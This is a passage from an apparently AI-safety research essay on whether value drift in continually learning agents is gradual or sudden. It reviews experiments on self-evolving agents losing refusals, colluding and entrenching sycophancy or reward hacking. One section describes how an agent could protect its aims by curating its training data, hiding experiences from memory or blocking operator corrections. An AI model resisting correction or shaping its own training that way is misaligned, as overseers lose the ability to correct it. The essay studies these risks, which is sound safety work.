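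But the theory assumes that every learner starts with the same prior and gets its data only from the previous learner. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, meet the first condition by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the same base model in each generation. But a continual learner carries its changed weights forward, so its "prior" changes too.

An agent's influence on what it learns from can completely change the outcome. Suppose a single Bayesian learner starts out 60% confident in the first of two languages, keeps producing examples according to its current beliefs, and treats each one as new evidence. Over time it becomes certain of one language rather than returning to 60% confidence, and there is a 60% chance that it settles on the first. Two identical agents could therefore end up with opposite dispositions purely because of chance differences in their early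 outputs. Measuring the average drift of many agents wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shifts in their beliefs cancel out on average.

Outside data also limits how far the theory applies to real agents. Customers, test results and corrections all carry information that didn't come from the model, and a closed chain has no such source. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) observe that learners in a closed chain eventually learn nothing they didn't already know, but prove that making each training session slightly longer than the last can preserve what the first learner was taught.

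### What a sudden jump needs

An agent's drift can run away without jumping. For a jump, self-reinforcement has to be weak while drift is small and then rise steeply.

Self-selection could produce this pattern if two of its routes work together. For example, an agent might attempt to mislead customers at a rate proportional to its drift $x$ and, when grading its own work, approve those attempts at a rate also proportional to $x$. Training reinforces only attempts that are both made and approved, so reinforcement grows with $x^2$, and doubling the drift quadruples the reinforcement. With an independent grader, whose approval rate doesn't depend on $x$, reinforcement would grow linearly.

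Reinforcement can't keep growing like this for ever, because eventually the agent attempts and approves nearly everything. A simple equation with both features is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.1x + 0.1\,\frac{x^2}{0.09+x^2}$$

The first term represents correction and the second represents reinforcement. The equation is a special case of a model of shallow lakes in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001), where $x$ stands for the nutrients that make the water murky. The numbers here are illustrative, and $x$ is in arbitrary units, not percentage points.

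| Level $x$ | Reinforcement | Correction | Net change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0027 | 0.0050 | −0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.0308 | 0.0200 | +0.0108 |
| 0.50 | 0.0735 | 0.0500 | +0.0235 |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.0917 | 0.1000 | −0.0083 |

The level has two stable values, 0 and 0.9. It also stays constant at exactly 0.1, but any small disturbance there sends it toward one of the stable values, so 0.1 is a *tipping point*. If a bad week raises an agent's level to 0.09, the level returns to 0, but if it reaches 0.11, it keeps rising to 0.9.

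In this model, loop gain varies with $x$. Near $x = 0$, a little extra drift causes almost no reinforcement, so the gain is close to 0. It is 1.8 at the tipping point and 0.2 at the upper state. An operator who measured the gain in a well-behaved agent would correctly find it low, but could not use that measurement to predict what happens at $x = 0.1$.

A steady push from outside can also cause a jump. If the push is 0.0020 per step, the agent settles at about 0.03. At 0.0025, the lower resting state no longer exists. The agent then takes about 190 steps to move from 0 to 0.1, almost stopping halfway, and fewer than 50 more to reach 0.8. The slow stretch looks just like drift levelling off. Scheffer and colleagues similarly warn that ecosystems often show little sign of an approaching shift.

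#### Getting back

Removing the push doesn't bring the agent back, because 0.9 is a resting state even without a push. The operator has to raise correction above about 0.167, where the upper resting state disappears. If correction rises only from 0.10 to 0.16, the agent improves from 0.9 to 0.4 and stays there, and it returns to 0.9 if correction drops back to 0.10. Correction of 0.10 would have kept the agent near 0 after any disturbance that left it below the tipping point, so recovery takes about two-thirds more correction than prevention.

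A second way back is to move the level below 0.1 in one go, after which ordinary correction lowers it the rest of the way. Scheffer and colleagues report that temporarily removing much of a lake's fish can restore clear water permanently if the nutrient level isn't too high. For an agent, the equivalent would be a burst of corrective training or a return to earlier weights. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a few dozen steps of training on good data nearly eliminated misalignment on general questions, so a burst might work. But if some drift survived in contexts that the correction didn't cover, the agent could still be above the tipping point there while passing its tests elsewhere.

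A sudden change in an agent's values may reflect a tipping point, but a sudden change in its work could also have caused it. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, stress the need to verify that an abrupt shift comes from alternative stable states, because such shifts call for quite different management. One test would be to remove the suspected cause and continue normal correction. If the drift fades, the agent probably had only one stable state under those conditions.

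It is also unclear whether reinforcement in real agents is steep enough to cause a jump. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-reinforcing loop in agents that read a history of their own rewarded actions, but the measured decline was mostly gradual, and the agents' weights never changed.

### Loops that prevent drift

The same feedback can protect a good disposition. In the lakes Scheffer and colleagues describe, underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. An honest agent might similarly report its own failed tests, which gives its operator accurate data to train it on. An agent that filters its own training data might discard its dishonest attempts. If it discarded 90% of the bad examples that reached it, the outside push $d$ would fall to a tenth of its original size.

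The protection from self-filtering would weaken as the agent drifted, because a less honest agent would discard fewer dishonest attempts. Self-filtering could therefore keep an agent very stable near its original state but let it drift faster once it had moved some distance away.

Ren and colleagues call bias amplification a double-edged sword because iterated learning can turn a model's slight prior preference for a good rule over a bad one into near certainty. Feedback may also discourage a bad habit that doesn't succeed. Han and colleagues found that early failures deterred their simulated agents from colluding when collusion needed six or all eight of them to succeed. In such cases, self-reinforcement $a$ is negative, and the agent drifts less than it would without self-selection.

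An agent might also stop drifting because it protects its present aims. If training would make it want something else, it would probably become less likely to achieve what it wants now. An agent that understood this would have a reason to choose work that leaves its aims unchanged, keep certain experiences out of its memory, or behave during training so that the update changes little. This reasoning applies to almost any aim, good or bad.

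Self-protection wouldn't necessarily lower the level at which drift settles. Suppose an agent blocks 90% of every change to its aims, including the operator's corrections. With $d = 0.1$, $c = 0.10$ and no other self-selection, drift still settles at 1 point but takes ten times as long to get there. If the agent blocks 90% of the corrections and none of the outside push, perhaps because corrections are easier to recognize, drift settles at 10 points.

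Small changes could get past this defence too. An agent that doesn't notice a slight shift in its aims will protect the shifted aims, so a long series of unnoticed shifts could still take it far from its original aims. The agent would also need to predict which experiences will change it, which even researchers with full access to a model find hard. The defence also depends on how much control the agent has over its training data. If the operator assigns the tasks, uses an independent grader and picks the training examples, the agent can influence its training only through its behaviour on those tasks.

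If an agent successfully protected its aims, its values would stop drifting, but the drift that had already happened would remain. Correcting the agent would be easiest before it began protecting them.

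## Whether observed drift has been gradual or sudden

In theory, drift that feeds on itself can grow smoothly, level off or jump. Several teams have watched models change over repeated rounds of training or work, and one describes its result as a tipping point. How such results apply to a continually learning agent depends on whether the model's weights changed, whether the model influenced what it learned from, and whether the researchers tested often enough to see a jump. The starting point also matters, because in the tipping-point model a well-behaved agent's drift hardly reinforces itself until the agent has drifted some way.

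### Sudden onset when the data is fixed

In an ordinary fine-tuning run, the model does not influence its training data, so a sudden shift in its values must come from the training process or from how researchers measure the shift. Some researchers have reported a *phase transition*, an abrupt reorganization of the model's internal representations, at the onset of emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues looked for one in their Qwen model and found none that reliably predicted when misalignment would begin. The representations swung back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

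A cut-off in the scoring can make gradual drift look sudden. Take the usual cut-off of 30 out of 100, and suppose the average score falls steadily while single answers scatter around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points (invented numbers):

| Training step | Average score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 75 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 60 | 2% |
| 300 | 45 | 16% |
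| 400 | 30 | 50% |

The average falls linearly, but the misalignment rate stays close to zero for half the run and then rises by 34 points in the last quarter. Anyone who plotted only the misalignment rate would probably report that the drift began suddenly.

The way a model picks its words can have a similar effect. Many safety tests use *greedy decoding*, where the model always writes the most probable next token. If the probability that a reply opens with a refusal slips from 51% to 49%, the greedy answer can flip from refusing to complying. A single question can therefore show a jump when the underlying change is tiny. (In the mixing experiments, too, some single questions showed sudden rises that the average didn't.)

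Averaging can also hide jumps. If ten training runs each jump at a different step, their average rises gradually. Researchers can guard against mistaking gradual drift for sudden drift, or the reverse, by plotting every run separately, reporting average scores alongside rates, and testing more saved models around any apparent jump. Gradual drift looks less steep when the tested models are closer together in training, while a true jump still looks steep.

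### Models that train on their own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model trains by inventing coding tasks and solving them. They ran it for 200 steps on two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights each. Every ten steps, they measured how often each model responded safely to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Safety declined as training went on, and they conclude that each step of self-improvement adds to a gradual, persistent erosion.

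This may well be right, but the published curves are weak evidence for it because the team smoothed them with LOWESS, which replaces each measurement with a value from a line fitted to its neighbours. At a common default setting, the neighbours are two-thirds of all the points, or about 13 out of 20. A fall that happened entirely between steps 90 and 100 would then look like a slope across much of the run. Even the raw measurements couldn't distinguish a jump in one step from a decline spread over ten.

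The training also began from models that had not been trained as chat assistants. They had less safety training to lose than a commercial product, and some of the decline may have come from the models getting better at following instructions of any kind.

Shao and colleagues also compared a computer-use agent called SEAgent before and after it trained on tasks chosen to target its own recent failures. The agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but afterward it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. This is a large change, but two snapshots can't show whether it was gradual or sudden.

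#### Repeated self-distillation

In *self-distillation*, a model acts as its own teacher. The teacher sees a prompt plus some extra text, such as feedback, and the student learns to produce the same token probabilities without that text. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated this process many times, using each updated student as the next teacher. They trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", was the same every time.

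Adding either cue to a prompt didn't make the original models more compliant. But with "Excellent", training on answers the teacher had written raised compliance on 440 other harmful requests from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. When the student wrote the answers instead, compliance reached 47% to 57%. A control cue that told the model not to help lowered compliance or left it about the same.

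The result also held without a meaningless cue, in a version where a simulated user commented on Qwen3's answers. The user was instructed to accept refusals and put no pressure on the model, and it praised the first refusals, but compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. When the user instead added general advice to each request and the model trained on the teacher's answers, compliance reached as much as 64%.

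Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the rise as gradual. However, they report results from whichever epoch had the highest combined score on their two safety tests, so the percentages show the models at their worst rather than at the end of training. The tests also measure the loss of refusals rather than broad misalignment.

The effect depended on the choice of prompts. Training on random harmless prompts didn't cause it. But when the researchers used a gradient-based method to pick harmless prompts that would push the model towards unsafe answers, compliance rose from 31% to 53% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 70% in Phi-4, even when the student wrote the answers. An agent that chose its own tasks could pick similar prompts by accident, and neither the agent nor its operator would see anything harmful in them.

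### Changes in memory and conversation

Most experiments on "self-evolving" agents change the text that the model reads, not its weights. In Shao and colleagues' main memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and summarized strategies from its attempts. With those summaries in its context, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The team measured refusals only before the first round and after the last, so most of the drop could have come from a single summary.

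Another memory agent was followed more closely, with a test after every ten of its 100 simulated customer-service interactions. But each test had only ten queries, so a single unsafe answer changed the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points, and chance alone could produce what looks like a jump.

#### The "alignment tipping process"

Han and colleagues let models solve math problems either with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7 units, or by reasoning without it, at a cost of 0.2. They showed each model between zero and five easy problems, with a record of what it had done and earned, and then tested it on hard problems where the tool often helps. Each easy problem in the prompt counts as one "round". The table gives the percentage of hard problems on which three Qwen models used the tool. Two of them had already received training that encouraged tool use, by GRPO or by DPO, a form of preference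 training.

| Easy problems shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 41.4 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 58.6 | 45.2 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 52.9 | 38.2 | 32.5 | 27.4 | 24.8 |

The GRPO model's decline looks gradual. It lost about a fifth of its remaining tool use with each easy problem, and the largest fall came first. Han and colleagues say that the sharpest drop in the Qwen models came between the second and third easy problems, but in the table it comes earlier for all three. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 157 problems, which would give each an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences between steps may be noise. A fourth model, GPT-4.1-mini, dropped from 58.6% to 45.2% after two easy problems and then stayed between 45% and 50%.

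It is also debatable whether learning to skip the tool is a change in values. Skipping it on easy problems saves money and rarely reduces accuracy, so the models learned something sensible but applied it too widely, and the GRPO model's accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

In the same paper, groups of eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some instructed to raise it and others to lower it. An agent violated its role if its proposal didn't move in its assigned direction. For the ordinary Qwen model, most of the rise in violations came right after the first round. Violations by the GPT models started to rise faster around the third round, which Han and colleagues call a tipping point. The DPO model kept to its role throughout. Six rounds are too few to tell whether violations by the GPT models would have kept accelerating or soon levelled off.

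#### A game with a real threshold

Their collusion game comes closer to a tipping point. Eight agents each decide whether to collude, and collusion succeeds only if at least $t$ of them do. In one example, colluding multiplies an agent's capital by 1.2 if it succeeds and by 0.8 if it fails, and the other agents' capital stays the same. After each of three rounds, every agent sees what the others did. Collusion spread when $t$ was two or four and mostly died out when it was six or eight.

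These payoffs make it possible to calculate where the tipping point should be. Colluding pays on average if its chance of success is above one half. If each of the other seven agents colludes independently with probability $p$, that chance is

$$P(\text{at least } t-1 \text{ of the other 7 collude})$$

and it reaches one half at these values of $p$:

| Colluders needed | Break-even rate among the others |
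|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

An agent that expects collusion to exceed the break-even rate gains by joining in, which makes collusion more common. If it expects less, it gains by staying out. When four colluders were needed, 76.8% of the ordinary Qwen3-8B agents colluded at first. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, and the GRPO figure is almost exactly the break-even rate. In one GRPO group, five agents happened to collude in the first round, then seven, then all eight. A group that started with three might have moved toward no collusion instead. An average over many such groups could change slowly even if every group moved quickly to one extreme.

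This is good evidence that language-model agents can respond to a threshold. But the researchers put the threshold into the rules of the game, and the agents' weights never changed. For a continual learner to change suddenly in the same way, its training would have to contain a comparable threshold, for example because a fraud works only when several copies of the agent take part.

#### Models that edit their own instructions

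*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes the agents with the most freedom to change themselves. Six models each rewrote their own system prompt, tested new versions in conversation, and decided when to stop. In some of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned goal, while in others it had to make itself happier or better.

Stroganov reports that no model pursued explicitly negative goals in the 18 runs without an assigned goal, based on a keyword search of the 134 prompts the models wrote in those runs. The search found no words about domination, deception or power-seeking. This is mildly reassuring about what models write without an assigned goal, but it doesn't cover the other 36 runs in the same way, and a model that writes a prompt praising honesty may not behave honestly.

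The runs included both gradual and sudden changes. In the happiness task, GPT-4o's early prompts described it as an AI, but those references were gone by the tenth version, and the last versions read like a human wellness philosophy. In one run of the same task, Grok-4 dropped its brand name at the first edit and renamed itself "Lumen". Gemini-3 Pro often replaced its whole persona from one version to the next.

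How fast a model seemed to drift also depended on the measure. In one run, GPT-4o wrote 101 versions of its prompt without deciding to stop, and about 30% of the words in a typical new version were new. When a blind judge compared answers from 20 pairs of consecutive versions in GPT-4o's improvement runs, it showed no reliable preference in any pair. The wording changed quickly, but behaviour hardly changed from one version to the next. Small changes in behaviour could still add up over 100 versions, and comparing only consecutive versions would miss them.

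#### Edits that take effect at once

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal-assistant agents that could edit their instructions, memory or tools. Each agent first worked through ordinary tasks and learned from feedback. The team then switched off learning and gave the agent tasks in which a previously useful habit might be unsafe. One agent had rewritten a tool that removed sensitive details by default so that it removed them only on request.

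The agents that had learned from experience failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matching agents that hadn't learned failed none. This contrast greatly overstates the usual effect, because the researchers had searched for tasks that the learning agent would fail and the other would pass. Across all the candidate tasks they tried, the learning agents failed 32% of the time and the others 24%. That difference is still far larger than chance would explain, but even these candidates came from a search for failures.

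Das and colleagues tested safety only after learning had ended, so they couldn't have seen a sudden change, but their examples suggest how one could happen. A single edited line can change what an agent does on every later task, whereas the learning rate limits how far a weight update moves the model. Sudden change may therefore be more common in agents that rewrite their own text than in agents that update their weights, so evidence from one kind is a poor guide to the timing of drift in the other.

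### Chains of newly trained models

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tracked drift over 20 generations of models trained partly on text written by earlier generations. Every generation started from a fresh model with 1 to 2 billion weights, so drift could accumulate only in the data. They scored 250 texts from every generation, so a sudden change from one generation to the next would have shown up.

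On a set of tweets, quality and diversity fell over the generations, and they fell more when models had written a larger share of the new data. There was almost no decline when that share was one-sixteenth, and raising it beyond one-half made little further difference. In 1,600 chains built from 800 groups of texts, larger losses were associated with more varied wording and lower quality in the human data.

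These effects mostly stayed within one kind of text. When the models trained on Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia together, only 3 of the 21 significant effects crossed from one source to another. If an agent's dispositions behave similarly, bad experience in one part of its work might cause a lot of drift there and little elsewhere, which would fit the evidence on conditional misalignment.

Kovač and colleagues also varied the political lean of a set of tweets by US senators. Generated tweets moved progressively towards neutral content as extreme ones became rarer, but the average lean moved differently depending on where it started. Strong leanings in either direction weakened, a moderate left lean grew stronger, and a moderate right lean turned into a left one.

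A steady pull towards one resting level slightly left of centre would produce all of these changes without a tipping point. Suppose the resting level is −0.2 on an invented scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and each chain moves halfway there. A strong right lean of 0.8 weakens to 0.3, and a moderate one of 0.1 becomes −0.05. A moderate left lean of −0.1 grows to −0.15, while a strong one of −0.8 weakens to −0.5. The pull presumably comes from the base models' existing leanings, as the theory of iterated learning predicts, so the same pull may not act on an agent that keeps its changed weights.

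### Models that are already misaligned

Nearly all these experiments began with models that behaved normally. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute instead began by fine-tuning open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to show one of four faults. They then had each model generate answers to new prompts and trained it on those answers. Some versions of the procedure also used the model's own confidence or judgment to choose or score the answers.

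The models often improved when trained on their own answers. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs, and reward hacking usually fell as well. *Sycophancy*, agreeing with users even when they are wrong, usually grew; it fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that a fault fades if it appears inconsistently across answers but becomes entrenched if the model shows it reliably. Much of the improvement came simply from training on the model's own answers, without selecting among them.

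They also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases misalignment if misaligned answers tend to score higher, and reduces it if they tend to score lower. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are misaligned and it always scores those highest. The highest-scoring of three answers is misaligned 27% of the time. If the model learned to match that rate and repeated the process, the next two rounds would give 61% and 94%. If it always scored misaligned answers lowest, the first round would reduce the rate to 0.1%.

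A rule that rewards agreement could instead create a tipping point. Suppose a system draws two independent answers, each either good or bad in the same way, and keeps them only if they match. If the model gives bad answers at a rate $p$, the rate among the kept answers is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

This turns 40% into 31% but 60% into 69%, so repeated training would push a rate that starts below 50% towards zero and one that starts above 50% towards 100%. Africa and Mani ran only one round and compared models before and after it, so their results show whether a fault becomes more or less common at first, but not whether such a threshold exists.

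*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, reports that training the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned version made it misaligned too, especially in tests of its behaviour as an agent. Self-descriptions from the original model had no similar effect. Training on a misaligned model's answers to ordinary prompts may therefore do little harm, while training on its statements about itself may do a lot. In both studies, though, the researchers chose what the model would write about.

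The table compares the main experiments with the situation of a continually learning agent.

| Experiment | Weights updated? | Model's influence on its data | Misaligned at the start? | Timing of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding tasks | Yes | Invented and solved the tasks | No | Every 10 steps, then smoothed |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | No | Wrote its own strategies | No | Before and after |
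| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Yes | Wrote the answers | No | During training; highest scores reported |
| Han and colleagues, tool use | No | Own choices on assigned problems | No | After each added problem |
| Han and colleagues, collusion | No | Actions formed a shared history | No | Each of 3 rounds |
| Stroganov | No | Wrote, tested and approved edits | No | Every version, mainly its wording |
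| Das and colleagues | No | Edited instructions, memory or tools | No | After learning ended |
| Kovač and colleagues | New model each time | Earlier models wrote part of the data | Political lean varied | Every generation |
| Africa and Mani | Yes | Wrote and sometimes scored answers | Yes | Before and after one round |

### The missing experiment

In a brief search of preprints, we found no experiment in which an already misaligned model chose the data for its own weight updates. One may exist, but without it we can't say whether choosing its own data makes a real model's drift keep accelerating.

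Such an experiment could start with two copies of a model, one of them fine-tuned until about 10% of its answers were misaligned. Both would work from the same large set of tasks, including some where a dishonest shortcut is rewarded. In some runs, each copy would choose its tasks and decide which attempts to train on. In others, the researchers would assign both at random. Running each combination with and without replay of trusted examples would give eight conditions. The researchers could also swap the two copies' choices, so that the misaligned copy trained on tasks the normal one had picked. This would separate the effect of the choices from the effect of the misaligned copy's changed weights.

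Comparing the results from chosen and assigned data would give an estimate of loop gain, the ratio of self-reinforcement to correction. Suppose the misaligned copy starts 10 points above the normal one. If the gap shrinks by 0.5 points per update with assigned data, correction is 5% per update. If it shrinks by only 0.2 points with chosen data, self-reinforcement is 3% per update and the loop gain is 3%/5%, or 0.6. This estimate covers only the choice of tasks and attempts, because the model writes its own answers even when its tasks are assigned.

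To find a tipping point, the researchers would need to repeat the runs from several starting levels, say with 5%, 20% and 40% of answers misaligned. If the gap shrank in runs that started at the lower levels and grew in runs that started at the higher ones, the tipping point would lie between them.

They would also need to measure misalignment after every update. With 800 answers per test and a misalignment rate near 5%, each measurement has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a jump of 3 points between updates would usually be detectable but a jump of 1 point wouldn't. Five runs of 100 updates in each of the eight conditions would require 3.2 million graded answers. A first pass could reduce the grading by saving the weights after every update, testing every tenth version, and then testing the versions in between wherever the rate had changed. Some of the questions should resemble the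 agent's recent work, to catch conditional misalignment.

Tools for choosing training data already exist. Yang and colleagues describe a project that trained a filter on a Llama model's ratings to select web pages of high educational value. A researcher could instead have a misaligned model rate candidate data for its own next update. The runs with replay would be the most useful to operators. If trusted examples brought an agent back from 10% misalignment but not from 40%, an operator would know roughly how early correction has to begin.
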